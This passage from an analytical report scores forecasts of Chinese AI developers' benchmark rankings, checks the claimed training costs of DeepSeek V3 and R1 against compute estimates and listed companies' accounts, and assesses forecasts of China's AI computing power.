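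All three forecasts appear to have been on the right side of 50%, but the scoring casts doubt on the Anthropic one. The community's baseline score on that question was −28.7, which is possible only with less than 50% on the true outcome and corresponds to a steady forecast of about 41%. Either the forecast rose to 65% during the day or Metaculus combined the answers differently for scoring. The Brier score is 0.12 at 65% and 0.35 at 41%.

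Forecasting crowds gave Chinese developers very little chance of ranking first. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, concerned Arena's leader on 14 November 2025. It listed no Chinese company by name. When it closed, the forecast was 0% for "Another organization" and 93% for Google, which won. Google also won a similar question for 30 September 2025, which closed with the same catch-all option at 1%. A question for 22 May 2026 included "A Chinese organization" as an option, which stood at 5.71% in December 2025.

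Polymarket's traders were equally doubtful. Struct's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 in 2025* records 893 traders and $338,000 in bets on that question, with the last trades pricing a yes at a tenth of a cent. Orrery's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* (2026) lists the version for 30 June 2026 at 2% on 18 May. By July 2026 no Chinese model had taken and held first place on Arena's overall leaderboard, so all of these doubts were justified.

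However, most of these figures date from the last days or weeks of a question, when much of the uncertainty had gone, and a price of 0.1 cents just before a deadline involves little forecasting. Accrue's *Will DeepSeek have a #1 AI model this year*, which appears to cover 2025, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu at 0%. It also lists a trader who bought "no" on DeepSeek at an average of 78.2 cents, so a "yes" must have cost roughly 22 cents at some point, which gives a Brier score of about 0.05.

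One question had a Chinese company as the favourite. Good Judgment Open asked, on behalf of the drug company Roche, who would lead MedHELM, a set of medical tests for language models, on 30 September 2025. DeepSeek's R1 was already first in June, scoring 0.663 against 0.641 for OpenAI's o3-mini, and was still first in September. By the end, the 108 forecasters gave DeepSeek an 87% chance, according to Good Judgment Open.

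The 87% figure makes the crowd look more accurate than it was over the life of the question. The site ranks people by how far their Brier score is below the median forecaster's, averaged over that period. It uses the version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. The best person on the MedHELM question was 0.43 below the median. Scores can't be negative, so the median forecaster must have averaged at least 0.43. A 50–50 split between DeepSeek and OpenAI would have scored 0.5. The typical forecaster was evidently unsure for much of the summer that R1 would stay ahead. This may have been another underestimate of DeepSeek, or people may have expected newer American models to appear on the leaderboard sooner than they did.

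### The question that RAND voided

A second RAND question could have tested whether forecasters had adjusted after R1. On 1 May 2025, the platform asked forecasters what DeepSeek's best model would score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on 31 December. R1 scored 60 at the time. According to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for DeepSeek's highest scoring* (2025), only final published scores would count, not estimates.

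The question's wording did not cover what would happen if Artificial Analysis changed its formula. In a comment on RAND Forecasting Initiative, one forecaster imagined that DeepSeek would release R2 in June and score 88, OpenAI would respond with a model that scored 90, and Artificial Analysis would conclude that its test had become too easy. The forecaster expected DeepSeek to release one or two new models during the year and gain a few points.

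An administrator later voided the question without giving a reason on its page, most likely because the formula had changed, as Artificial Analysis has often revised the index. Voiding the question was fairer than scoring people on a number whose meaning had changed, but it also removed one of the few numerical forecasts of a Chinese developer's progress.

### How a prediction became a hit

Resolution criteria mattered most for the *State of AI Report*, an annual review that grades its predictions a year later. Its 2025 edition predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier "on a major leaderboard", and gave LMArena and Artificial Analysis as examples. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on WebDev, Arena's leaderboard for building websites. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction a hit because of this result, but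 noted that Kimi K3 led on one task and not overall.

In July 2026, a few months earlier, the same organisation had set a stricter standard. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* required a result to cover broad capability, not just a narrow subtask, and to survive routine updates of the leaderboard. No Chinese model had met that standard. Kimi K3 had come third on the Artificial Analysis index. Axios reported that it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, but Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model.

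There is a case for counting the prediction as a hit. It did not specify an overall ranking, it named Arena as an example, and the stricter reading came nine months later. But the loose reading makes the prediction very easy to satisfy. DeepSeek was first on MedHELM at the end of September 2025, around the time of the prediction, and that result is excluded only by the word "major" in the prediction. Anyone who had relied on the July page and bet on a miss would have had good reason to dispute the grade.

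The choice between the two readings matters more than any difference in forecasting skill. Someone who had put 60% on the prediction would get a Brier score of 0.16 if it counted as a hit and 0.36 if it counted as a miss. The *State of AI Report* attaches no probabilities, so if its predictions are treated as certain, the score is either a perfect 0 or the worst possible 1. The report recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses for its 2025 predictions, and the stricter reading would leave only one hit. Its record since 2018 would hardly change, falling from 33 hits in 69 predictions to 32.

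Two of its earlier predictions also succeeded because of Chinese results. In 2018 it forecast that a lab in China would make a significant research breakthrough. It counted a win in a video-recognition contest and a fast training run for an image model, so the prediction's success depended largely on how it interpreted "significant". In 2024 it forecast that an open-source rival would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks, and DeepSeek's R1 counted as a hit. The margins in DeepSeek's own paper were tiny. On SWE-bench Verified, R1 scored 49.2% and o1 48.9%, a difference of one or two problems out of 500.

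Even the markets on first place at Arena had different rules on ties. A tie for first place was enough in the markets for 2025 and June 2026, as Struct's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30* shows for the June market. In Struct's *DeepSeek better than all OpenAI models before March*, 650 traders bet on whether a DeepSeek model would score above every OpenAI model by 28 February 2025, and a tie did not count. Two markets that run to the end of 2026 also exclude ties with an American model.

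The questions also differed in timing. Struct's *Will DeepSeek be #1 model before April* required DeepSeek to be in first place on just one day between 23 January and 31 March 2025, and Struct's *Will DeepSeek be #1 model before July* extends the same wording to June. Good Judgment Open asked about a single day. If a Chinese model had led for a week in February and then fallen back, the answer would have been yes on Polymarket and no on a question about the end of March. Forecasters answering different questions could therefore give different probabilities for "a Chinese model in first place" while expecting the same events.

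### Recorded Future's estimate

Professional analysts usually publish estimates that aren't tied to a fixed question, but some are specific enough to check. On 8 May 2025, Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats, estimated in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones and that the gap was narrowing. It based this on Elo scores from users' votes, other benchmarks and the views of industry experts.

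The estimate of the lag was good. On Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, o1 first passed R1's level in December 2024, so if R1 was still the best Chinese model in May, the lag was a little under five months. The claim about the trend was less accurate, because the lag on release days roughly doubled between July and December 2025. Kimi K3, released more than a year after the estimate, only partly reversed the increase.

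Recorded Future also judged that China was unlikely to surpass the United States "sustainably" by 2030. It compared the two countries on funding, regulation, talent, the spread of AI through the economy, model performance and computing power, and found no area in which China clearly led. It assumed that American developers would keep up their pace. Nothing so far contradicts the forecast, but no one will be able to calculate a Brier score for it even in 2030, because "unlikely" is not a number and Recorded Future did not specify how long a lead must last to count as sustained.

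The company added that Chinese models might outperform American ones at times or in some sectors. This came true, with DeepSeek first on MedHELM within a month, but a win on any test would have fulfilled the forecast.

### The same year in AI as a whole

Forecasters' errors about China look less unusual when compared with their errors about AI in general. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were a different group from RAND's and Metaculus's forecasters, but they answered similar questions over much the same period.

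| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
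| Americans who name computers or technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts of benchmark scores were close, with a slight tendency to be too low. The largest error was on Cybench, where many respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores. Some of the accuracy on mathematics and programming came from information that arrived while the survey was open, when OpenAI's o3 raised the starting scores to 24% and 71.7% respectively.

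The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three questions resolved yes. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% throughout. The RAND crowd also gave 30% on a question that resolved yes, for the same score of 0.49 as on the weapons question, so its miss was no worse than a well-informed group's on a question unrelated to China.

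Forecasts of revenue were too low partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure. It listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By December the real total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which few people expected.

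### The record so far

The Brier scores below use the 0-to-1 scale and the probabilities shown, most of which are the last ones before the question closed.

| Forecast | Source | Dates | Forecasters | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese model in Arena's top three | RAND Forecasting Initiative | Oct 2024 to Jan 2025 | 88 | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Frontier lab in China before 2026 | dschwarz and will_aldred | May 2023 to May 2024 | 136 | 83% | Yes | 0.03 |
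| Frontier Chinese model before 2027 | Metaculus | Jan to Feb 2024 | 37 | 81% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Chinese model above all of Anthropic's | Metaculus | Mar 2025 | 32 | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chinese model above all of OpenAI's | Metaculus | Mar 2025 | 32 | 26.1% | No | 0.07 |
| Chinese model above all of Google's | Metaculus | Mar 2025 | 32 | 25% | No | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek first on MedHELM | Good Judgment Open | Jun to Sep 2025 | 108 | 87% | Yes | 0.02 |
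| Unnamed organisation first on Arena | Good Judgment Open | Jun to Sep 2025 | 128 | 1% | No | 0.00 |
| Unnamed organisation first on Arena | Good Judgment Open | Dec 2024 to Nov 2025 | 67 | 0% | No | 0.00 |
| Chinese organisation first on Arena | Good Judgment Open | May 2025 to May 2026 | – | 5.71% (December) | No | 0.00 |
| Chinese model first on Arena in 2025 | Polymarket, via Struct | To Dec 2025 | 893 | 0.1% | No | 0.00 |
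| Chinese model first on Arena by June 2026 | Polymarket, via Orrery | Nov 2025 to Jun 2026 | 710 | 2% (May) | No | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek's Artificial Analysis score | RAND Forecasting Initiative | May to Dec 2025 | – | – | Void | – |
| Chinese lab overtakes on a major leaderboard | State of AI Report | 2025 to 2026 | – | None given | Hit, disputable | – |
| Chinese models three to six months behind | Recorded Future | May 2025 | – | None given | About five months | – |

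The average Brier score over the twelve scored questions is 0.07. That would be excellent if the questions were hard, but five of them were long shots that the crowd had almost ruled out. The average over the other seven is 0.12, and the RAND question contributes more than half of their total. If R1 had stopped at fourth place and no other Chinese model had reached the top three within the year, the average over those seven would have been 0.06.

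Those seven probabilities add up to almost exactly four expected yeses, and there were five. A difference of one could easily be chance, so the sample is not good evidence that forecasters systematically underrated Chinese developers, but it doesn't rule that out. The three Metaculus questions from March 2025 were about the same leaderboard on the same day, so the seven questions provide perhaps as much evidence as four or five independent ones.

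The sample is thinnest for the period before R1, which people argue about most. Only the RAND question from that period was about whether a Chinese model would come close to the top of a capability ranking. The two earlier Metaculus questions had much lower thresholds, and people answered the later ones after seeing R1. The only scored forecasts that support the popular belief that forecasters failed to foresee DeepSeek therefore came from 88 people, who gave a 30% chance to something that happened.

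## How well did analysts judge what Chinese models cost?

Before December 2024, most public figures for the cost of a frontier model started at $100 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4 had cost more than that to train. Amodei put then-current models at $100 million and those in training at closer to $1 billion. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* quotes both men and notes that neither explained what his figure covered. In mid-2024, Amodei projected that a single model could eventually cost $100 billion or more, according to ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water*.

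DeepSeek also reported using fewer chips than expected. Willison's *DeepSeek v3* quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as writing that a model as good as DeepSeek-V3 was supposed to need a cluster of about 16,000 chips. DeepSeek said it had used 2,048.

### Where the $5.6 million comes from

DeepSeek published its figures with V3 in December 2024. It trained the model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with export controls. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek counts in GPU-hours, meaning one chip running for one hour. Each trillion tokens (fragments of text, usually shorter than a word) took 180,000 GPU-hours, and the training data contained 14.8 trillion tokens:

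14.8 × 180,000 = 2,664,000 GPU-hours

Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours and the final tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2,788,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The $2 price is notional, since DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a range of $1.50 to $3, which would put V3's cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million. The figure covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek wrote that it left out earlier research and trial runs on designs and data.

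Outsiders can check the hours against the model's training compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to process the text and four to adjust the parameters afterwards. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Only 37 billion parameters are active for any one token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

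Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* rounds this to 3 × 10²⁴. An H800 can do at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that DeepSeek used, so the reported hours imply that the chips worked at about 23% of their maximum speed, which is unremarkable. If DeepSeek had understated its hours, the true utilisation would be even lower. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and thought it more puzzling that the run had cost so much. It attributed the high cost to the large amount of data that a mixture-of-experts model has to move between chips.

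*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours using a similar method. Both checks rely on DeepSeek's token count, which nobody outside the company can verify. V3's parameter count is public because the model is open-weight.

A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also makes the figure easier to believe. Willison notes that Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours on about the same amount of text, 11 times as many as DeepSeek. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times the 37 billion that DeepSeek's model uses, which is enough to explain the difference in hours.

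### Two opposite mistakes

For a month the $5.6 million figure attracted little attention outside the industry. DeepSeek then released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later its app replaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On 27 January Nvidia's market value fell by about $600 billion, or about 17%. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies to ever*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a record and puts the total loss for American AI infrastructure stocks at nearly $1 trillion. NBC New York puts the combined loss of Nvidia and the chipmaker Broadcom at $800 billion.

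The popular explanation, that a small Chinese company had matched for millions what had cost American companies billions, compared the cost of one training run with the American companies' total spending.

Others went to the opposite extreme and argued that DeepSeek had hidden the true cost. They most often cited a figure from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. Its report *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate. The report called the $6 million headline wrong and compared it to treating one item on a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. This is a fair objection to the headline, but it doesn't make DeepSeek's number false. At least one news report presented the SemiAnalysis estimate as the model's real cost, but the servers last for years,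 train other models and answer customers' requests, and DeepSeek shares them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of.

The two figures are compatible, because an hourly price of about $2 is consistent with a billion-dollar fleet. If the $2.5 billion for servers and operation pays for four years of continuous use of 50,000 chips, about the number SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek could use, each chip-hour costs $1.45 and V3's final run costs $4 million. If the same sum covers only three years, a chip-hour costs $1.94 and the run costs $5.4 million. Idle chips would raise the cost of each useful hour.

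The table shows how much the result depends on what is compared. Its range of $20 million to $50 million for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an interpretation of Amodei's statement that the model cost "a few $10M's". The yearly figure for DeepSeek is the SemiAnalysis total spread over four years.

| Comparison | DeepSeek | American company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run against a year of research computing | $5.6 million (V3) | $5 billion (OpenAI, 2024) | DeepSeek about 900 times cheaper |
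| All servers against one final run | $1.6 billion | $20–50 million (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | DeepSeek 32 to 80 times dearer |
| Final run against final run | $5.6 million (V3) | $20–50 million (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | DeepSeek 4 to 9 times cheaper |
| A year of computing against a year of computing | about $640 million | $5 billion (OpenAI, 2024) | DeepSeek about 8 times cheaper |

Only the last two rows can be compared with each other, and only roughly, because DeepSeek's yearly figure includes serving customers while OpenAI's covers only research and development.

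The fall in share prices is harder to judge as a forecast. Some investors presumably sold because they expected cheaper training to reduce demand for chips, but others may have reacted to a strong new competitor. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, called the drop in Nvidia's shares baffling. He argued that companies put every efficiency gain into training better models and so end up spending more. Patel and colleagues wrote in the same week that DeepSeek's models were already increasing demand for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

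### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei accepted the $6 million at face value but denied that it was a breakthrough in cost. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so a new model of equal quality should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 to be worse than the American models, as if it had been trained on half the budget. On these estimates, V3 would be on trend if it cost about an eighth as much as the American models.

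V3 is exactly on this trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $45 million, eight times V3's $5.6 million. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 should have cost $3.75 million, and its actual cost was about 50% higher.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that V3 was worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the two were equally good, the trend implies a cost of $7.5 million to $10 million, starting from the same $30 million, and V3 was cheaper than expected. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that V3 scored lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the programming test SWE-bench Verified (42.0% against 50.8%) but higher on the mathematics test MATH-500 (90.2% against 78.3%). The fourfold rate is also uncertain. In 2020, Amodei's team had estimated only 1.68-fold a year from better algorithms alone, though Patel and colleagues also cite estimates of fourfold.

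Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, was defending export controls, and would not give Claude's exact cost. But his conclusion holds up reasonably well, since V3 is within about a factor of two of the trend on any of these assumptions. The old belief that a model near the frontier had to cost $100 million was wrong by late 2024, and would soon have been wrong even without DeepSeek. The frontier itself did become more expensive, as expected. OpenAI spent about $500 million on the final training runs for the models it released in the period Denain and Wu cover, including GPT-4.5.

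His claim that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American labs was less convincing. The table above suggests that OpenAI spent about eight times as much as DeepSeek.

### R1 and the $294,000

DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The company did not disclose the cost until September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* gives a total of 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek ran 512 H800 GPUs for 198 hours to make a preliminary model, R1-Zero, and for another 80 hours to make R1. It used about 5,000 more GPU-hours to create training data.

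The CTV News headline *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* repeats the January mistake, and ITPro compared the sum with Amodei's $100 billion projection. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model. The two final runs cost $5.87 million together, so the headline figure leaves out 95% of that total. It also leaves out experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips.

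The disclosure lets us check what analysts said in January. Amodei thought that making R1 from V3 had "probably" been very cheap, and he was right. Epoch AI estimated about $1 million, which it considered equally likely to be too high or too low, and this was 3.4 times the disclosed cost. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had withheld the amount of computing because it would reveal how many chips the company had. If the disclosed figures are correct, it would have revealed little, because the two runs needed only 512 chips and took less than twelve days.

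Epoch AI's cost estimate was fairly close partly because two errors offset each other. Epoch AI assumed, from DeepSeek's earlier work, that the model wrote 65,536 answers in each of 8,000 training steps, or 524 million answers. The *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives 512 answers per step over 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million. With a hundredth of the answers, R1-Zero would have cost about $10,000 under Epoch AI's other assumptions, but DeepSeek reported $202,000. The answers must have been longer than Epoch AI assumed, or the chips must have used much less of their capacity, or both. Epoch AI had considered utilisation below about 5% unrealistic, but Denain and Wu's later model allows for as little as 1% in reinforcement learning.

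### What the listed companies spent

DeepSeek does not publish company accounts, but Z.ai and MiniMax, a Chinese start-up that makes language and video models, had to disclose theirs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both companies' listing documents include what they spent on computing for research and development. Denain and Wu used these figures to estimate the share spent on final training runs. For each model released in the period the figures cover, they estimated the number of operations in its final run, converted that into GPU-hours and multiplied by a rental price. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different prices and utilisation rates to see how uncertain the result was.

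| Company | Period | Research computing | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

At all three companies, most of the money went to experiments, creating training data and models that were never released. The difference between MiniMax and the others is less certain because it depends on MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, whose final training run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share MiniMax spent on final runs falls to 12.2%, but this is an underestimate because the research total still includes work on those models.

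Denain and Wu expected followers to devote a larger share of their spending to final runs, because a company that already knows what works should be able to skip some experiments. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that followers still have to pay for experiments, despite what they learn from the leaders.

These shares allow a rough guess at DeepSeek's research costs. If training V3 and R1 took 10% to 23% of the computing used to develop them, all of that computing cost between $26 million and $59 million. This is far more than $5.6 million but far less than the $640 million a year implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate. The gap may exist because DeepSeek runs many more experiments than its competitors, or because it uses most of its chips for customers and for High-Flyer's trading. SemiAnalysis may also have overestimated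 the size of the chip fleet.

MiniMax's accounts are the easiest to interpret. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reports that the company has no training clusters of its own, so its bills for rented computing include the cost of hardware. Z.ai owns some equipment, and its $216 million figure excludes that cost.

Z.ai's later accounts show its research costs still rising. Its unaudited *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports research and development expenses of 2,131 million yuan (roughly $300 million), 34% more than a year earlier and 2.2 times the company's revenue. These expenses cover more than computing.

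### Why a low price says little about cost

Customers pay for a model by the token, and the price has to cover the cost of serving it, which is the cost of the chips and electricity that produce the answers. Training is a separate expense that comes before the first sale. A company can charge more than it costs to serve a model and still be far from recovering what it spent on research.

DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Many people took the 27-fold difference as a measure of DeepSeek's efficiency. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's markup. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers, and noted that Google sold a comparable reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, for less than R1.

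If o1 and R1 cost the same to serve and DeepSeek made no profit, the price difference would mean that OpenAI had a gross margin of 96% on o1, with only 4% of the price going on serving it. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's gross margin across all its products at 40% in 2025, using figures from The Information. One product can have a much higher margin than the whole company, but R1 was probably also cheaper to serve, by an amount that can't be worked out from the prices.

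Prices also change while the model stays the same. In January 2025 DeepSeek offered V3 at $0.30 per million output tokens, down from a regular price of $1.10. An estimate of V3's cost based on its price would have varied by a factor of almost four, depending on the day.

The cost of serving a model also depends on the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares R1 on two generations of Nvidia hardware at the same speed per user. A million tokens cost $0.59 on the H100, about seven times the $0.082 they cost on the newer GB200. A Chinese company that can't buy the newer chips may therefore pay more to run its model than an American competitor does, even if its model is more efficient.

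Z.ai's recent results show that prices can be a poor guide to costs. The company raised prices by 30% and ended discounts for new customers in February 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). A JP Morgan analyst told China Daily (2026) that its token price had risen 83% between the new year and the start of April. Yet its gross margin fell from 50% in the first half of 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, because the cost of sales grew faster than revenue. Z.ai had blamed an earlier decline partly on the growing share of its cloud business, which earns less than the systems it installs for customers.

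The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were cutting prices. MiniMax's revenue almost quadrupled in the same half-year, to $116.6 million, while its adjusted net loss more than doubled. Price cuts in this market may reflect lower costs, but investors may also be paying for them by covering developers' losses.

### Questions to ask of a cost claim

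The published cost of MiniMax-M1, a language model from 2025, is even lower than V3's. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists it at $0.53 million.

- **Which stages of training does the figure cover?** M1's covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 chips. Before that, MiniMax had trained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 46 billion active parameters, this took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. At V3's speed and $2 an hour, it would have cost $3.4 million, six times the published figure.
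- **Did anyone pay this amount?** M1's figure works out at about $2.05 per GPU-hour. MiniMax rents its chips, so this may be close to a real bill. For a company that owns its chips, an hourly price is an assumption.
- **What did the company spend on the work that led to the run?** MiniMax's research computing over four quarters came to $141 million, of which $0.53 million is 0.4%. The $141 million also paid for other models, so it is an upper limit for M1, and it excludes salaries.
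- **Does the other side of the comparison cover the same things?** A forecaster who sets M1's $0.53 million against an American model needs the cost of that model's reinforcement learning alone, and needs to allow for any difference in date and quality.
- **Is it a cost at all?** If the claim rests on what customers pay, the forecaster also needs the company's gross margin, and whether that margin is for the one model or for everything the company sells.

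## How accurate were forecasts of China's computing power?

To forecast how much computing power a Chinese developer can use for training, an analyst has to multiply four estimates: the number of AI chips that China obtains, their speed, the share of them that the developer controls, and the share of those that it can spare for training. Overestimating each by 50% produces a forecast about five times the true figure.

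### From chips to a training run

Chips reach Chinese developers in four ways, and the first is domestic production. An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory that supplies them with data. The fastest type of memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, which Epoch AI assumes provide about 80% of the AI computing power that China produces. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes logic dies for the Ascend chips, and the memory maker CXMT has begun to produce HBM.

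Chinese companies can also buy the foreign chips that export controls allow, smuggle in better ones, or rent chips in data centres abroad. Renting doesn't add to the stock of chips inside China, but it lets Chinese developers use chips they may not be able to import.

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into H100 equivalents, so a chip with half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100. This conversion uses theoretical speed, but training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and many of them sit idle if the software or the network is poor. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent its own engineers, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that China's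 domestic chips were spread across many developers and tended to have high defect rates.

Serving customers uses much of the remaining computing power. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that daily demand already used the vast majority of his side's computing power. He estimated that American labs had 10 to 100 times the resources of Chinese labs, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026).

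### What AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), one of the supplements that explain the scenario's numbers, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow from 18 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. It projected that China's share would stay at around 12%, or 2.2 million, 4.8 million and 12 million H100 equivalents on those dates.

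China's four largest technology companies owned about 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2024. Dean put another 9% in a "rest of the world" category and assumed that Chinese users had about half of it, because so much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore. That brought his estimate of China's share to about 14%, a third of which depended on rental and smuggling.

In the scenario, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and merges the best researchers into a group around a fictional company, DeepCent. The group soon uses almost half of China's AI computing power, and more than 80% of new chips go to a single site beside a nuclear power plant. DeepCent is then about six months behind the leading American company.

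Many readers thought this underestimated China, and the AI Futures Project replied in *Why America Wins*. *Why America Wins* put the American share of advanced AI chips at 75%, China's at 15% and everyone else's at 10%, and predicted that these shares would stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and export controls had raised their computing costs by about 60%. If American companies paid the price without that increase, they were adding 6.4 times as much computing power as Chinese companies, so America's fivefold advantage should have grown slightly.

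Despite this advantage, the group expected China to be only three to six months behind through 2028, because a lab can train only with the chips it controls. OpenAI had 5% to 10% of the world's computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China had 15% of the world's computing power and put two-thirds of it into one national project by 2027, while the leading American project had 15% to 20% of the world total, the leading American developer's advantage would shrink from fivefold to between 1.5 and 2 times.

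Dean's supplement contains a growth rate that makes it possible to check the last step. He expected the leading company's computing power to grow 3.4-fold each year. If the Chinese project grows equally fast, the time it needs to reach the leader's present level is

lag in months = 12 × ln(American advantage) / ln(3.4)

This gives a lag of 4.0 months for a 1.5-fold computing advantage and 6.8 months for a twofold one, close to the group's three to six months. The lag rises to 15.8 months for a fivefold advantage and 22.6 months for a tenfold one. The short lag in AI 2027 therefore depended almost entirely on pooling.

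### What happened to each step

Dean's forecast of the world total for 2025 was good, though two errors may have offset each other. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google holds about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly 25% of the total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the stock tripled during 2025, while Dean had expected it to roughly double. If the 20 million is for the end of 2025, the stock at the start of the year was below 7 million, less than Dean's estimate of 8.5 million.

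His 2026 forecast was probably too low. He expected all manufacturers together to produce 25 million H100 equivalents, but Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's output alone at 23 million.

The post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* objected that Dean's production forecast almost completely ignored China. His production section does mainly cover Taiwanese and Korean suppliers, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so the omission barely affects the world total. Dean also expected Chinese chips to be about three years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch AI now puts them three to four years behind.

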